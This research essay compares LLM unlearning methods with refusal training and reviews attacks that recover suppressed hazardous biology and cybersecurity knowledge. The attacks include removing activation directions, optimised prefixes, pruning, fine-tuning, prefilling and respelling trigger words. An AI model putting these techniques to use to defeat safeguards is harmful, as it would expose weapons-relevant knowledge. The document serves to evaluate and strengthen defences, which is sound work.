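Some researchers argue that current unlearning only hides knowledge, as refusal training does, so an attacker only has to disable whatever blocks access to it. Łucki and colleagues make this argument most fully. They count unlearning as a failure if even one method restores a significant part of the lost accuracy, provided that method could not have taught the model the answers.

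They concluded that existing unlearning methods "are not different from safety training". The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) repeats the conclusion and calls their study the most comprehensive adversarial evaluation of these methods. The unlearning benchmark *ConceptGuard* (2026) treats the question as contested.

### One direction in an RMU model

The argument took shape in July 2024 with *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal post in which Arditi and Chughtai reported a few days' work on the internals of an RMU model. They ran the same hazardous prompts through Zephyr-7B and its RMU version and compared the activations layer by layer. The activations matched closely until layer 8, the layer targeted in RMU training, where they diverged abruptly and the RMU model's became much larger. Arditi and Chughtai inferred that RMU does almost nothing until a hazardous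 topic comes up, and then fills the later layers with noise.

A vector that large is easy to find. They averaged each model's activations at the last token of the hazardous prompts and subtracted one average from the other, which gives an estimate $\hat u$ of the junk direction, scaled to length 1. Then they ran the RMU model again while removing that component from every activation $h$:

$$h' = h - (\hat u^{\top}h)\,\hat u$$

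The subtraction changes only the component along $\hat u$ and adds no knowledge to the model. Removing the directions for both subjects stopped the model from writing gibberish and returned its activations most of the way to those of the original model. This let it regain 71% of the accuracy it had lost in biology and 45% in cybersecurity.

The repair did not recover everything. Arditi and Chughtai asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a particular antiviral drug. The original model named one, the RMU model produced little except blank lines, and the repaired model replied in fluent English that no such mutation is known. A model that had really lost the fact might well answer like that. They therefore proposed that RMU has a shallow effect, which adds junk, and a deeper one, which removes some access to the knowledge. They suspected that the deeper effect comes from repurposed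 neurons. RMU training changes what these neurons output but not what makes them fire, so neurons that used to contribute knowledge of the subject now contribute junk. Their preliminary checks were inconclusive. "Mostly shallow" is a fair description of the biology result, but in cybersecurity more than half of the gap remained.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which appeared a month earlier and also has Arditi as first author, applied the same subtraction to ordinary chat models. These models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but with one direction removed, they refused far less and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Refusal training and RMU thus both seemed to depend on a single direction.

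Refusal and unlearning do not depend on the same direction, though. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested a version of Llama-3-8B treated with ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU. Removing the refusal direction cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero, but its accuracy on hazardous biology did not change, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. Removing the junk direction from the same model recovered 61% of the gap, compared with 57% for plain RMU. The finding is narrow because this was the only one of six unlearned models with a clean refusal direction to remove. But it suggests that a jailbreak can defeat refusal completely and still leave RMU's noise in place, which supports the view that unlearning is more robust.

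The same post also gives reason to be cautious about treating newly correct answers as "recovered" knowledge. When the repaired models wrote out their reasoning, it supported only 40% to 47% of those answers, compared with 60% to 63% of the answers that had been correct throughout.

### A refusal model trained on the same topic

Undoing RMU by removing a direction shows that RMU is fragile, but not how a refusal-trained model would do under the same treatment. Łucki and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) tested RMU, NPO and DPO versions of Zephyr-7B with the same set of attacks.

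The refusal model makes the study useful because it was trained on the same hazardous topic as the unlearned models, so any advantage for unlearning could not come simply from more training on that topic. Łucki and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the training questions, about 10,000 from each of the benchmark's text collections. Half of the DPO training examples were hazardous questions. A quarter were harmless questions from the same field, with the correct answer as the preferred reply and a refusal as the rejected one. The remaining quarter came from ordinary conversations.

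As a result, the three protected models had similar accuracy before any attack. Unprotected Zephyr answered 64.4% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, compared with 29.9% with RMU, 29.5% with NPO and 27.9% with DPO. To restore the original accuracy, an attack had to recover 34.5, 34.9 and 36.5 points respectively, so the results are easy to compare.

More typical refusal training might not have produced such a drop. Scoring by letter gives a model no chance to decline, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) presents evidence that it suppresses refusal itself. A model that had only learned to apologise could score about as well as an undefended one, leaving no lost accuracy for an attack to recover. The DPO model's score did drop because the rejected replies in its training were the correct letters with their answers, so it had learned to avoid them as well as to refuse.

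The protection also depended on the prompt's format. Chat models are normally prompted through a chat template, fixed markup that separates the user's turn from the model's. An early DPO version, trained only on questions inside this markup, scored 28.7% with it and 46.8% without it. Anyone able to send the model raw text could have undone roughly half the protection by omitting the markup. Łucki and colleagues addressed this by applying the template to a random half of the training examples.

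The models are closely but imperfectly matched. The released RMU model covers both biology and cybersecurity, while Łucki and colleagues trained separate NPO and DPO models for each subject. The DPO model also lost the most general ability. Its MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 49.7%, while NPO's fell to 52.1% and RMU's by only one point. Few developers would accept a loss of more than eight points to make a model refuse questions on a single subject, so this is an unusually heavy-handed form of refusal training.

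### The optimised prefix

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) explains that standard GCG makes little progress against RMU because the noise leaves it with uninformative gradients. Łucki and colleagues therefore changed the search objective. Their enhanced GCG looks for text to put before the question, where it can keep the model from recognising the topic, and scores each candidate by how closely the protected model's activations match those of the original Zephyr. They optimised on only six questions, which the original model had answered correctly and the protected one had not. The resulting prefixes were universal, meaning that a single string worked across the whole benchmark.

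The table gives percentage accuracy on the 1,273 biology questions, with the recovered share in brackets. Only the prefix attack works through the prompt.

| Attack | What the attacker touches | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Optimised prefix | Prompt | 53.9 (70%) | 46.0 (47%) | 49.0 (58%) |
| Reading answers from inner layers | Activations, without changing them | 31.8 (6%) | 38.6 (26%) | 48.2 (56%) |
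| Removing directions | Activations | 64.7 (101%) | 45.1 (45%) | 50.7 (62%) |
| Pruning | Weights | 54.0 (70%) | 40.4 (31%) | 50.4 (62%) |
| Fine-tuning on five hazardous examples | Weights | 62.4 (94%) | 47.4 (51%) | 57.3 (81%) |

The prefix restored 24.0 of the 34.5 points that RMU had removed, 16.5 of the 34.9 that NPO had removed, and 21.1 of the 36.5 that DPO had removed. DPO, the refusal-training method, therefore falls between the two unlearning methods. If unlearning were inherently more robust, both unlearned models should have recovered less than the refusal-trained model, but the model trained with RMU, the leading unlearning method for hazardous knowledge at the time, recovered more.

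With this many questions, chance alone can move an accuracy by about 2.7 points either way, so the three-point difference between NPO and DPO may be due to chance. RMU's larger loss is less likely to be due to chance in the questions, but the search also adds variation. Some strings that Łucki and colleagues found worked only with the chat template and others only without it, and changing the template alone moved one string's result from 31.2% to 51.4%. They also adapted the attack to RMU, for example by giving more weight to the earliest tokens, but did not adapt it comparably to refusal. RMU's 70% may partly reflect this extra effort, and the DPO model might have lost more than 58% to an attack built to break refusal.

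The three methods rank differently in the other settings that Łucki and colleagues tried. Their appendices report plain accuracies, and the prefix results below are recovered shares calculated from them.

| Setting | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, no chat template | 70% | 47% | 58% |
| Biology, chat template | 62% | 55% | 53% |
| Cybersecurity, no chat template | 51% | 43% | 35% |
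| Cybersecurity, chat template | 32% | 46% | 29% |

In every setting except the one in the paper's main table, biology without the template, the attack recovered the smallest share of the lost score from the refusal-trained DPO model. This is weak evidence that refusal training is more robust. DPO's lead over NPO in biology with the template is tiny. In cybersecurity, the DPO model had lost only about nine points without the template and seven with it, so a chance change of one point shifts its recovered share by 11 to 14 percentage points. Still, NPO's result in the main table is the only one that could show an advantage for unlearning under this attack.

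Two later papers cast doubt on the size of the effect. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, report the same 53.9% when they score answer letters, but only 26.3% when the model has to write out its answer. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports a re-run that recovered almost no biology knowledge from an RMU model.

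Łucki and colleagues had noticed part of this problem. They collected 24 prefixes that worked on RMU to varying degrees and measured how natural the resulting text was. Prefixes that made the model write coherently about a hazardous topic were fairly easy to find, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes with the highest accuracy did not always restore readable text. An attacker who wants instructions needs text that is both readable and correct, and a multiple-choice score measures neither the writing nor the explanation. A judge that scores replies on willingness and fluency would have made the opposite error, counting some confidently wrong answers as successful jailbreaks.

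### Evidence that the knowledge survived

Someone who can only write prompts cannot carry out the attacks in the remaining rows of the table, but those attacks are better evidence that the knowledge survived.

Removing directions restored the RMU model's accuracy completely, to 64.7%. Łucki and colleagues allowed a different direction at each layer, whereas Arditi and Chughtai had removed the same ones throughout. In cybersecurity, the per-layer method raised RMU's accuracy from 27.7% to 41.6%, closing 93% of the gap, compared with 45% in the earlier post. The "deep" part of RMU that Arditi and Chughtai thought they saw may therefore have reflected a limit of their method, at least as measured by multiple-choice accuracy. NPO and DPO were harder to undo this way. Removing a direction at a single layer raised their accuracy to 38% at most, compared with 56.7% for RMU, so NPO and DPO seem to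 spread their effect through the network.

Łucki and colleagues pruned the unlearned models by deleting weights that mattered for the hazardous questions but not for general ones. Deleting 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model, 2.0% in the NPO model and 2.4% in the DPO model raised each model's score on the hazardous questions by at least ten points. Deleting weights would be unlikely to improve a model's answers unless some of those weights had been suppressing knowledge the model still contained.

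The row on inner layers is the exception to the general pattern. The logit lens turns activations partway through the network into predicted words, which can show whether the answer is present before the last layers suppress it. It often revealed the answer in the DPO model but almost never in the RMU model. This is a real difference between the methods, and it agrees with the earlier finding by Li and colleagues that simple probes learn little from RMU's activations. But it is poor evidence that RMU removed the knowledge, since other attacks recovered everything the logit lens had missed.

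Fine-tuning, the most familiar way to undo refusal training, also undid unlearning. Training on ten examples from the harmless biology set raised accuracy to 61.6% for RMU, 57.0% for DPO and 52.7% for NPO. A thousand examples restored all three to the original model's accuracy. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that training on public medical articles could lead an unlearned model to produce harmful output.

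One objection to any fine-tuning result is that the training itself taught the model something. Feng and colleagues show that this worry is reasonable. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU biographies existed, on multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in those biographies. Its accuracy also rose on questions it had not seen, although nothing in the training should have revealed the answers. The questions evidently share patterns that a model can learn without knowing any of the facts.

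Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed their test around this objection. They start from a definition. Suppose $Y$ is the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. An unlearning procedure $U$ has removed the answer from the weights $\theta$ only if the treated weights carry no information about it:

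$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity does not help predict the other. So if the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different.

No one can compute how much unlearned information remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger approximate it. They unlearn a set of facts chosen to be as independent of one another as possible, retrain the model on four-fifths of them, and test it on the last fifth. Relearning the years of 628 historical events doesn't help a model with the other 157 unless those years are still in its weights. They tested a form of gradient ascent with a retain term, training on wrong answers, and RMU, mainly on Llama-3-8B. For facts from the original training run, when unlearning left general ability nearly intact, retraining recovered at least 88% of the pre-unlearning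 accuracy with every method.

Their 88% overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because it divides one accuracy by another without subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions after the same retraining, 88% of that would be about 53%. Guessing would score 25%, so the unlearned model would have recovered about 79% of the original's advantage over guessing. A model that had lost all the knowledge would still show a ratio of 42%. The corrected figure is still high. They also found signs that unlearning appears more robust when the model learned the facts in a late round of fine-tuning, as with the invented biographies in TOFU, so tests on such facts may overstate its robustness.

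Together, these results make it hard to argue that RMU deletes most of what it suppresses, but they do not show that any prompt can recover the knowledge. Feng and colleagues treat fine-tuning as an upper bound on what other attacks can extract, which is consistent with the table, where fine-tuning recovered more than the prefix did from all three models. Since the upper bound for RMU is 94%, a real prompt attack could recover anywhere from 0% to 94%.

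### What the prompts could not do

Ordinary prompting did fail against RMU in informal trials by Łucki and colleagues. They paraphrased hazardous questions to avoid telltale words, translated them into less common languages, put harmful examples in the context and tampered with the chat template. None of this made the model noticeably more responsive. Prefilling also failed, even with part of a correct answer, because the model could not recover once it began producing noise.

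The prefilling result does contrast with refusal training, at least in its plainer forms. In Zhang, Yang and colleagues' experiments, prefilling succeeded against SFT models at least 85% of the time. But Łucki and colleagues describe their prefilling trials only for RMU and without scores, so it is unclear whether the DPO model would have withstood the same prompts. Deeb and Roger point out that hand-crafted attacks have since broken RMU, despite its resistance to many automated ones.

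The prefix attack succeeded where these failed, but finding the prefixes required access that users of a hosted model lack. Łucki and colleagues assumed an attacker who could inspect the protected model and who either had the original model or could approximate it by fine-tuning. They acknowledge that RMU's developers had promised protection only against black-box attackers. They justify assuming a stronger attacker by arguing that this tests whether the knowledge is gone and that capable open models are increasingly common.

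They also concede that NPO "shows signs of deep unlearning". In every row of the biology table, attacks recovered less hazardous knowledge from the NPO model than from the DPO model. NPO also reduced general ability, lowering the MMLU score by six points, and removing directions lowered it further to 45.6%. Such damage can make a model look robust, as in Lu and colleagues' test with random tokens, but it cannot fully explain this result, because the DPO model lost even more on MMLU and still gave back more of the hazardous knowledge. The broad claim that unlearning is no different from safety training therefore fits RMU better than NPO, even on the paper's own evidence.

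RMU resembles refusal in its behaviour as well as its scores. Łucki and colleagues traced the noise through one hazardous question and found that it began partway through a technical word and affected every token after that. The model also did not distinguish well-meant questions from malicious ones. When asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands and then produced nonsense. RMU seems to react to certain words, much as a badly trained refusal model does, so a prompt that disguises those words could get past it.

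Łucki and colleagues used this in another attack that works only through the input. They used the model's activations to find the words that set off the noise, then altered the spelling of those words. Similar alterations at regular intervals had made no significant difference. The targeted alterations brought the RMU model's score to within 2.2 points of the unprotected model's on the same altered questions. They also raised the scores of the NPO and DPO models, although they weren't designed for those models.

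The altered questions also improved the accuracy of a much larger model, an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B, by up to 29%, even though the alterations came from Zephyr. Both models came from the same developers, which probably made the transfer easier than it would be against a company that kept its forget set and weights private.

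## The view that the two are not distinct kinds of safeguard

On a third view, the names "unlearning" and "refusal training" are poor guides to how well a safeguard will hold up. What matters is how far training lowers the probability of harmful output, and methods under either name can lower it a great deal or hardly at all. If $A$ is the set of prompts an attacker can find and $H$ is the set of all harmful answers, the developer wants to keep this quantity small:

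$$R(\theta)=\max_{x\in A}\ \sum_{y\in H}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The formula does not depend on why the probability is low. A model that has lost the facts and a model that always declines to state them would both score close to zero. Nobody can compute $R$, because the sets of prompts and answers are far too large to list. Attack success rates are measured on a sample of the prompts, and perplexity on a sample of the answers.

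### Three losses, two quantities

The losses themselves overlap more than their names suggest. Let $g$ be the gain in the refusal's log-probability since the start of training, and $d$ the drop in the harmful answer's:

$$g=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s\mid x)},\qquad d=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_h\mid x)}$$

For a single hazardous example, and leaving out the retain terms, the three losses become

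$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}=-g+\text{const},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=\log\big(1+e^{-\beta(g+d)}\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{NPO}}=\tfrac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{-\beta d}\big)$$

SFT on refusals depends only on $g$, NPO only on $d$, and DPO on their sum. Setting $g$ to zero turns DPO into NPO, apart from a constant factor. Zhang, Lin and colleagues derived NPO this way, treating each text in the forget set as a rejected answer with no preferred answer to pair it with. They also list an older unlearning loss that trains the model to give an uninformed reply such as "I don't know", which is the SFT loss with that reply in place of the refusal.

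Some unlearning defences use both quantities. Safe Unlearning has one term for $g$ and another for $d$, and its first paper, *Safe Unlearning*, concedes that this makes it "arguably similar" to DPO. The paper argues that DPO only widens the gap between the probabilities of the two answers and does not ensure that the harmful one becomes improbable enough. In its preliminary experiments, DPO often lowered the probability of the refusal as well, and the model then responded to jailbreaks with nonsense. DPO's loss permits this because it can be low even when $g$ is negative, as long as $d$ is large.

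Researchers disagree about whether DPO is refusal training or unlearning. Łucki and colleagues used it as their refusal baseline. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, list it as an unlearning method, without Zhang, Yang and colleagues' condition that $\beta$ be small.

### What a small β does

DPO can behave like either method, depending in large part on $\beta$. Suppose training brings the loss on one example down to 0.05. Solving $\log(1+e^{-\beta(g+d)})=0.05$ gives $\beta(g+d)\approx 2.97$. If $\beta$ is 1, the margin $g+d$ must be about 3 nats (units of natural logarithm), which is a factor of about 20 in relative probability. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it must be about 30 nats, a factor of about 8 trillion.

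The refusal's contribution to this margin, $g$, is limited because the refusal's probability cannot exceed 1. If that probability started at 1%, $g$ can be at most 4.6 nats. With $\beta$ at 1, raising it to about 20% is enough, and the harmful answer can stay as likely as before. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the harmful answer must contribute at least 25 nats by becoming about 80 billion times less likely. So a small $\beta$ can make refusal training suppress the harmful answer, though it need not. A long refusal in one particular wording might start with a probability below one in ten trillion, and then $g$ could cover the whole margin.

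The perplexities that Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured fit this picture, since their small-$\beta$ version of DPO made harmful answers far less probable under the model and resisted attacks much better. But the example explains only the direction of the difference, not its size. For Llama-3.1, raising the perplexity from 2.2 to 855,000 means lowering the log-probability by nearly 13 nats per token, or about 1,300 nats over a 100-token answer. Harmful answers have a lot in common, so each update probably lowers the probability of many of them at once.

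The first version of the paper compared a wider range of methods on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. As perplexity on harmful answers rose from 3.8 with SFT to about 1,300 with DPO, the success rate of jailbreaks on unseen questions fell from 69% to 12%. Safe Unlearning reached a perplexity of 110,000 and a success rate of 4%, while gradient ascent with a floor reached 860 million and 6%. Most of the drop in success rate had occurred by a perplexity of about a thousand, and there was no further drop beyond 100,000. Perplexity is still only a rough guide to how well a model resists jailbreaks, as RMU's results on Mistral showed.

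Llama-2-7B-Chat's developers trained it on about 100,000 safety examples and then used reinforcement learning, which can penalise harmful answers directly. Even so, its perplexity on harmful answers was only 3.1, and 38% of the jailbreaks worked. Zhang, Yang and colleagues conjecture that the model seldom wrote anything harmful after the first stage. Reinforcement learning of this kind learns only from what the model writes, so it had little to penalise. If they are right, refusal training can fail to suppress harmful answers because the model stops giving them in response to ordinary prompts too early in training.

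### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, doesn't fit well under either unlearning or refusal training. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) start from a chat model, usually one that already refuses harmful requests. They freeze one copy and attach small trainable adapters to another.

The method needs two sets of text. The first contains harmful answers. For models that refuse well, the researchers delete the user's request, because it would trigger a refusal and the activations that go with harmful writing might never appear. The second is a retain set of ordinary conversations and harmless XSTest questions. For Llama-3 it also includes refusals, to preserve the existing refusal mechanism.

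At step $t$ of $T$, both copies read a harmful text $x_s$ and a retain text $x_r$, and training minimises

$$\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_\theta(x_s),h_{\text{ref}}(x_s))\big)+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\lVert h_\theta(x_r)-h_{\text{ref}}(x_r)\rVert$$

The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The copies are identical at the start, so the cosine begins at 1 and falls as the adapters turn the harmful activations away from their old direction. Because the first term takes the maximum of the cosine and zero, it stops turning them once they are perpendicular. The second term keeps the activations on retain text close to their original values. Its weight grows from zero until the two terms count equally, so training first disrupts the harmful activations and then increasingly preserves the others. If an attack later gets the model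 to begin a harmful answer, the activations turn away from their old direction and the text usually becomes incoherent.

Zou and colleagues treat RMU as a member of the same family, with a fixed random vector as its target. They found the random vector unnecessary and awkward to tune. They also suggest, as future work, sending harmful activations towards the direction that represents refusal, a small change that would turn a close relative of RMU into a way of training refusals.

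Adding circuit breaking to Llama-3-8B, which was already refusal-trained, cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 84.9% to 3.3% and of GCG attacks from 44.5% to 2.5%. Averaged over plain requests and seven prompt attacks, the success rate fell from about 26% to 2.5%, while the MT-Bench score barely changed (8.05 to 8.00). Like unlearning, circuit breaking acts on the answer rather than the request. But it covers all kinds of harmful behaviour, and its loss function doesn't require the model to forget any facts.

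### One technique under two headings

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods and, separately, a group of models tuned to refuse. Circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and tamper attack resistance (TAR) appear in both groups. In latent adversarial training, an adversary disturbs the model's activations while it learns. TAR trains a model against a simulated attacker who fine-tunes it.

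The two groups differ in their data and scoring. For unlearning, Che and colleagues trained models on biology papers and measured WMDP accuracy. For refusal, they used models that other developers had trained to resist harmful requests in general, and a judge scored the models' compliance. Circuit breaking, which its inventors presented as a defence against jailbreaks, also got the best unlearning score of the eight methods. This score is the drop in hazardous accuracy minus any loss of general ability, scaled so that 1 is ideal. Circuit breaking scored 0.96 and RMU 0.84. On this evidence, "unlearning" and "refusal" describe what a developer wants to block, and the same training procedure can serve for both.

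One of the developers of RMU and WMDP came close to the same conclusion in the discussion beneath *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. After reading how much of RMU's effect came from injected noise, this developer was unsure whether RMU should still count as unlearning, or how to separate unlearning from robust refusal at all, and thought "circuit breaking" might be a better description. A co-author of the post replied that they personally pictured refusal as a classifier in front of the model and grouped circuit breaking with unlearning, but did not present this as settled usage. This distinction is in some tension with the post's finding that much of RMU's effect is shallow.

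### Unlearning by filter and unlearning by refusal

Embedding-corrupted prompts, a method presented as unlearning in 2024, does not change the model's weights, so by Deeb and Roger's definition it removes no knowledge. A separate classifier checks each prompt, and when it flags one as concerning the forgotten subject, the system adds noise to the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens at the model's input. The noise is tuned in advance so that the replies resemble those of a model without the knowledge. A user may be unable to tell the difference, but the method is an input filter, and any prompt on the subject that the classifier misses reaches the original model with all its knowledge.

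LUNAR (unlearning via neural activation redirection) changes the model, but it teaches something very like refusal. It redirects the activations for forgotten data towards regions where the model outputs that it does not know. *Red teaming LLM unlearning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls LUNAR state of the art on several unlearning benchmarks, including WMDP. The post also describes it as more targeted than RMU, which scatters the activations and makes the text less fluent, but demonstrates two ways the forgotten knowledge could leak.

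Refusals can also reveal what the developer wanted the model to forget. In September 2026, Au and colleagues showed that an attacker who sees only a model's text can work out the forgotten questions. The attacker starts with some prompts that the developer did not target for unlearning, recombines their names and question patterns, and looks for unusual refusals. They tested this on three models, three unlearning methods (DPO, NPO and LUNAR) and three sets of mostly invented facts. When the model had forgotten one person, or one pair of linked entities, the attack identified the target in every run. On the largest set, it used 5,000 of about 804,000 possible queries.

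The attack also reconstructed 97% of the forgotten prompts for DPO, 94% for NPO and 78% for LUNAR. A language-model judge counted a prompt as recovered if its topic matched. Only 59% of the reconstructions were genuine for DPO, 53% for NPO and 80% for LUNAR, and the rest were false alarms. LUNAR's refusals were evidently narrower, so they revealed less of the forget set but produced proportionally fewer false alarms.

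The attack recovers questions but not answers, which matters most for privacy. If a clinical assistant refuses only when someone links a particular patient to HIV treatment, the refusal reveals the link. A developer who blocks weapons biology has less to lose because the subject is not secret.

NPO's result is the most relevant to the classification. Au and colleagues describe NPO as training a model to refuse, although its loss contains only $d$ and no refusal. The models still produced replies that read as refusals, perhaps because a chat model can already decline and does so when its first answer becomes improbable. On one of the three datasets, the NPO models' replies shared no words with the forgotten answers, but the attack reconstructed 96% of the prompts.

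### A model that never saw the data

People who want to keep the two terms apart can reply that they describe different aims. Unlearning has a clear standard, which is a model never trained on the data, and a method that falls short of it has failed to unlearn. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) requires that nobody be able to recover the information by fine-tuning, probing or any other strategy. Refusal training does not aim to make the information unrecoverable.

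A refusal-trained model might resist prompts as well as one that met the standard, but its developer could find this out only by testing it. The standard is also stricter than necessary for a hosted model, because an attacker who can only write prompts cannot use knowledge that no prompt can elicit.

None of the main methods compared here meets the standard, and some overshoot it. A model never trained on a subject would have somewhat higher perplexity on a correct text about it, but would still predict ordinary English. Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so choosing among them at random would give a perplexity of the same size. Small-$\beta$ DPO raised its perplexity to 855,000, and Safe Unlearning raised Qwen2.5-3B's to about 260 trillion. A model can do worse than random only by giving the right words less probability than chance would, which indicates avoidance rather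 than ignorance. The NPO loss has the same flaw in theory, because it keeps falling until the harmful answer has zero probability, whereas an ignorant model would sometimes guess correctly. The gibberish produced by RMU and circuit breaking also fails to meet the standard.

The methods also fail when judged by what remains in the weights. Łucki and colleagues reversed RMU, NPO and DPO by fine-tuning, and Che and colleagues could undo every unlearning method that left general ability intact. One of these, ELM (erasure of language memory), trains a model to imitate one that knows nothing of the subject, which is at least close to the right goal. It cut accuracy on hazardous biology to 24%, about what guessing gives, but tampering with the model then raised accuracy to 71%, about the same as the original model's 70%. Only training on filtered data guarantees that a model meets the standard.

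There is some evidence that fine-tuning could bring a model closer to one that never saw the data. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025), unlearning that did not disrupt general performance survived a fine-tuning attack, while disruptive unlearning was usually reversible. A disruption of 0.1% on the retain set could be enough to lose the robustness. The paper uses this to explain why Deeb and Roger recovered so much, since they had allowed 5%. Surviving one kind of attack does not show that a model matches one that never saw the data. But if the result holds up, some unlearning would differ from refusal training in what it leaves in the weights, a difference that the losses of NPO and DPO give little reason to expect.

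## Whether attacks and scores designed for refusal can test unlearning

Researchers developed GCG, PAIR and prefilling to get past refusals. An unlearned model may withstand these attacks because it no longer has the knowledge, or because they target a refusal mechanism it doesn't have. ASR measures whether a model complies with a request, while WMDP accuracy measures whether it ranks the right answer first. A model can do either without the other, so one score can't substitute for the other.

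### Attacks on the opening of a reply

GCG and prefilling both exploit the fact that SFT on refusals mostly changes how a reply begins. Prefilling supplies a compliant opening, while GCG searches for a string $a$ that makes the model write one, $y^*$, by itself. The GCG search minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{GCG}}(a)=-\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,a)$$

Once a refusal-trained model has begun to comply, it tends to carry on, so a low loss usually means a successful jailbreak.

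RMU does not depend on how the answer opens, because its noise starts at a hazardous word in the prompt. Because prefilling failed against RMU, Łucki and colleagues concluded that a straightforward use of GCG must fail too. A GCG string can at most make the model write the target opening, and prefilling had already supplied such an opening without effect.

The position of the string matters too. GCG normally puts it after the request, but in a language model the activations for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A string at the end of the prompt therefore cannot change the activations at the hazardous word, where the noise begins.

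GCG would therefore fail against an RMU model whether the model had lost the knowledge or still had all of it underneath the noise, so the failure provides very little evidence about which is true. The same failure against a refusal-trained model would be more informative, because GCG targets the mechanism that protects that model.

### Why the search gets no useful gradient

GCG has a second difficulty with RMU, which would remain even with the right target. At each step, GCG uses the gradient of the loss to shortlist token swaps, then tests them and keeps the best.

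*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* explains why this search gets lost. It assumes that, after successful training, the activation of every token in a hazardous text lies close to the fixed vector that RMU aims for:

$$h=c\,u+\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small error. Let $e_i$ stand for the identity of the $i$-th token in the attacker's string and $J$ for the attacker's loss. A change of token can affect the loss only by way of the activations, so

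$$\nabla_{e_i}J=\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial e_i}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_h J=\left(\frac{\partial \varepsilon}{\partial e_i}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_h J$$

The second step holds because the developer fixed $c$ and $u$ before training, so only $\varepsilon$ varies with the prompt. The paper argues that as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the gradient approaches zero for every token, so GCG cannot use it to choose between swaps.

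A small error could still have a large gradient if it changes sharply from one token to the next. But GCG also tests the swaps on its shortlist by making them. If all of them leave the activations close to $cu$, the loss will hardly change whichever token the search picks, and the conclusion still holds.

It is less clear how small $\varepsilon$ is in practice. Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of different tokens in one hazardous question, at the last layer that RMU had changed. After the trigger word, the cosine similarities were above 0.8. If the errors were unrelated and perpendicular to $u$, a similarity of 0.8 would mean that $c^2/(c^2+\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2)=0.8$, so $\varepsilon$ would be half as long as $cu$. That is only a rough bound from one prompt, but it suggests that the gradient is weak and unreliable rather than absent. The tokens before the trigger word kept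 their normal, distinct activations, contrary to the assumption that every token moves.

The paper cites the WMDP benchmark's GCG test on two prompts as evidence for its account. The result is consistent with that account, but equally consistent with unlearning having removed the knowledge.

It is also unclear how far the account extends beyond RMU. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, which has the same first author, argues that NPO and DPO have a noise-like effect inside the model too. If $\ell$ is the loss on a hazardous text, $z$ its activation and $v$ a small random vector whose components have variance $\mu$, then on average

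$$\mathbb E_v\big[\ell(z+v)\big]\approx \ell(z)+\frac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla_z^2\,\ell(z)\big)$$

Wherever the loss curves upwards, the last term is positive, so noise raises the loss on hazardous text, as NPO and DPO are designed to do. This shows that adding noise works like raising the loss, but not that every way of raising the loss works like noise. The paper's measurements give some direct evidence that NPO and DPO do work like noise, because one of the layers just after the edited ones had become much less sensitive to injected noise in the NPO and DPO models, as it had in RMU. GCG may therefore have some of the same trouble with NPO and DPO models.

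### Gradient masking in image classifiers

Researchers studying adversarial examples (images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them) met this problem years earlier and called it gradient masking. A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the images that fool the classifier. For example, a classifier that first rounds every pixel to one of a few levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. An attack that follows the gradient fails, but many altered images would still fool the classifier. Attackers can find them by running the attack on a similar classifier without the rounding, or by using a search that needs no gradients.

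Łucki and colleagues cite several precedents for adaptive evaluation, including a 2017 paper that bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. They warn that unlearning by noise can look misleadingly good under GCG, because standard versions of the attack work poorly when activations are noisy.

One sign of masking is that an attack without gradients does better than one with them. In experiments by Zhang, Yang and colleagues on Mistral-7B, PAIR, which doesn't use gradients, beat GCG, which does, against RMU but lost to it against SFT. This is only weak evidence of masking. PAIR also beat GCG against DPO, circuit breaking and Safe Unlearning, perhaps because it rewords the request, and on Llama-3.1-8B the two attacks did about equally well against RMU.

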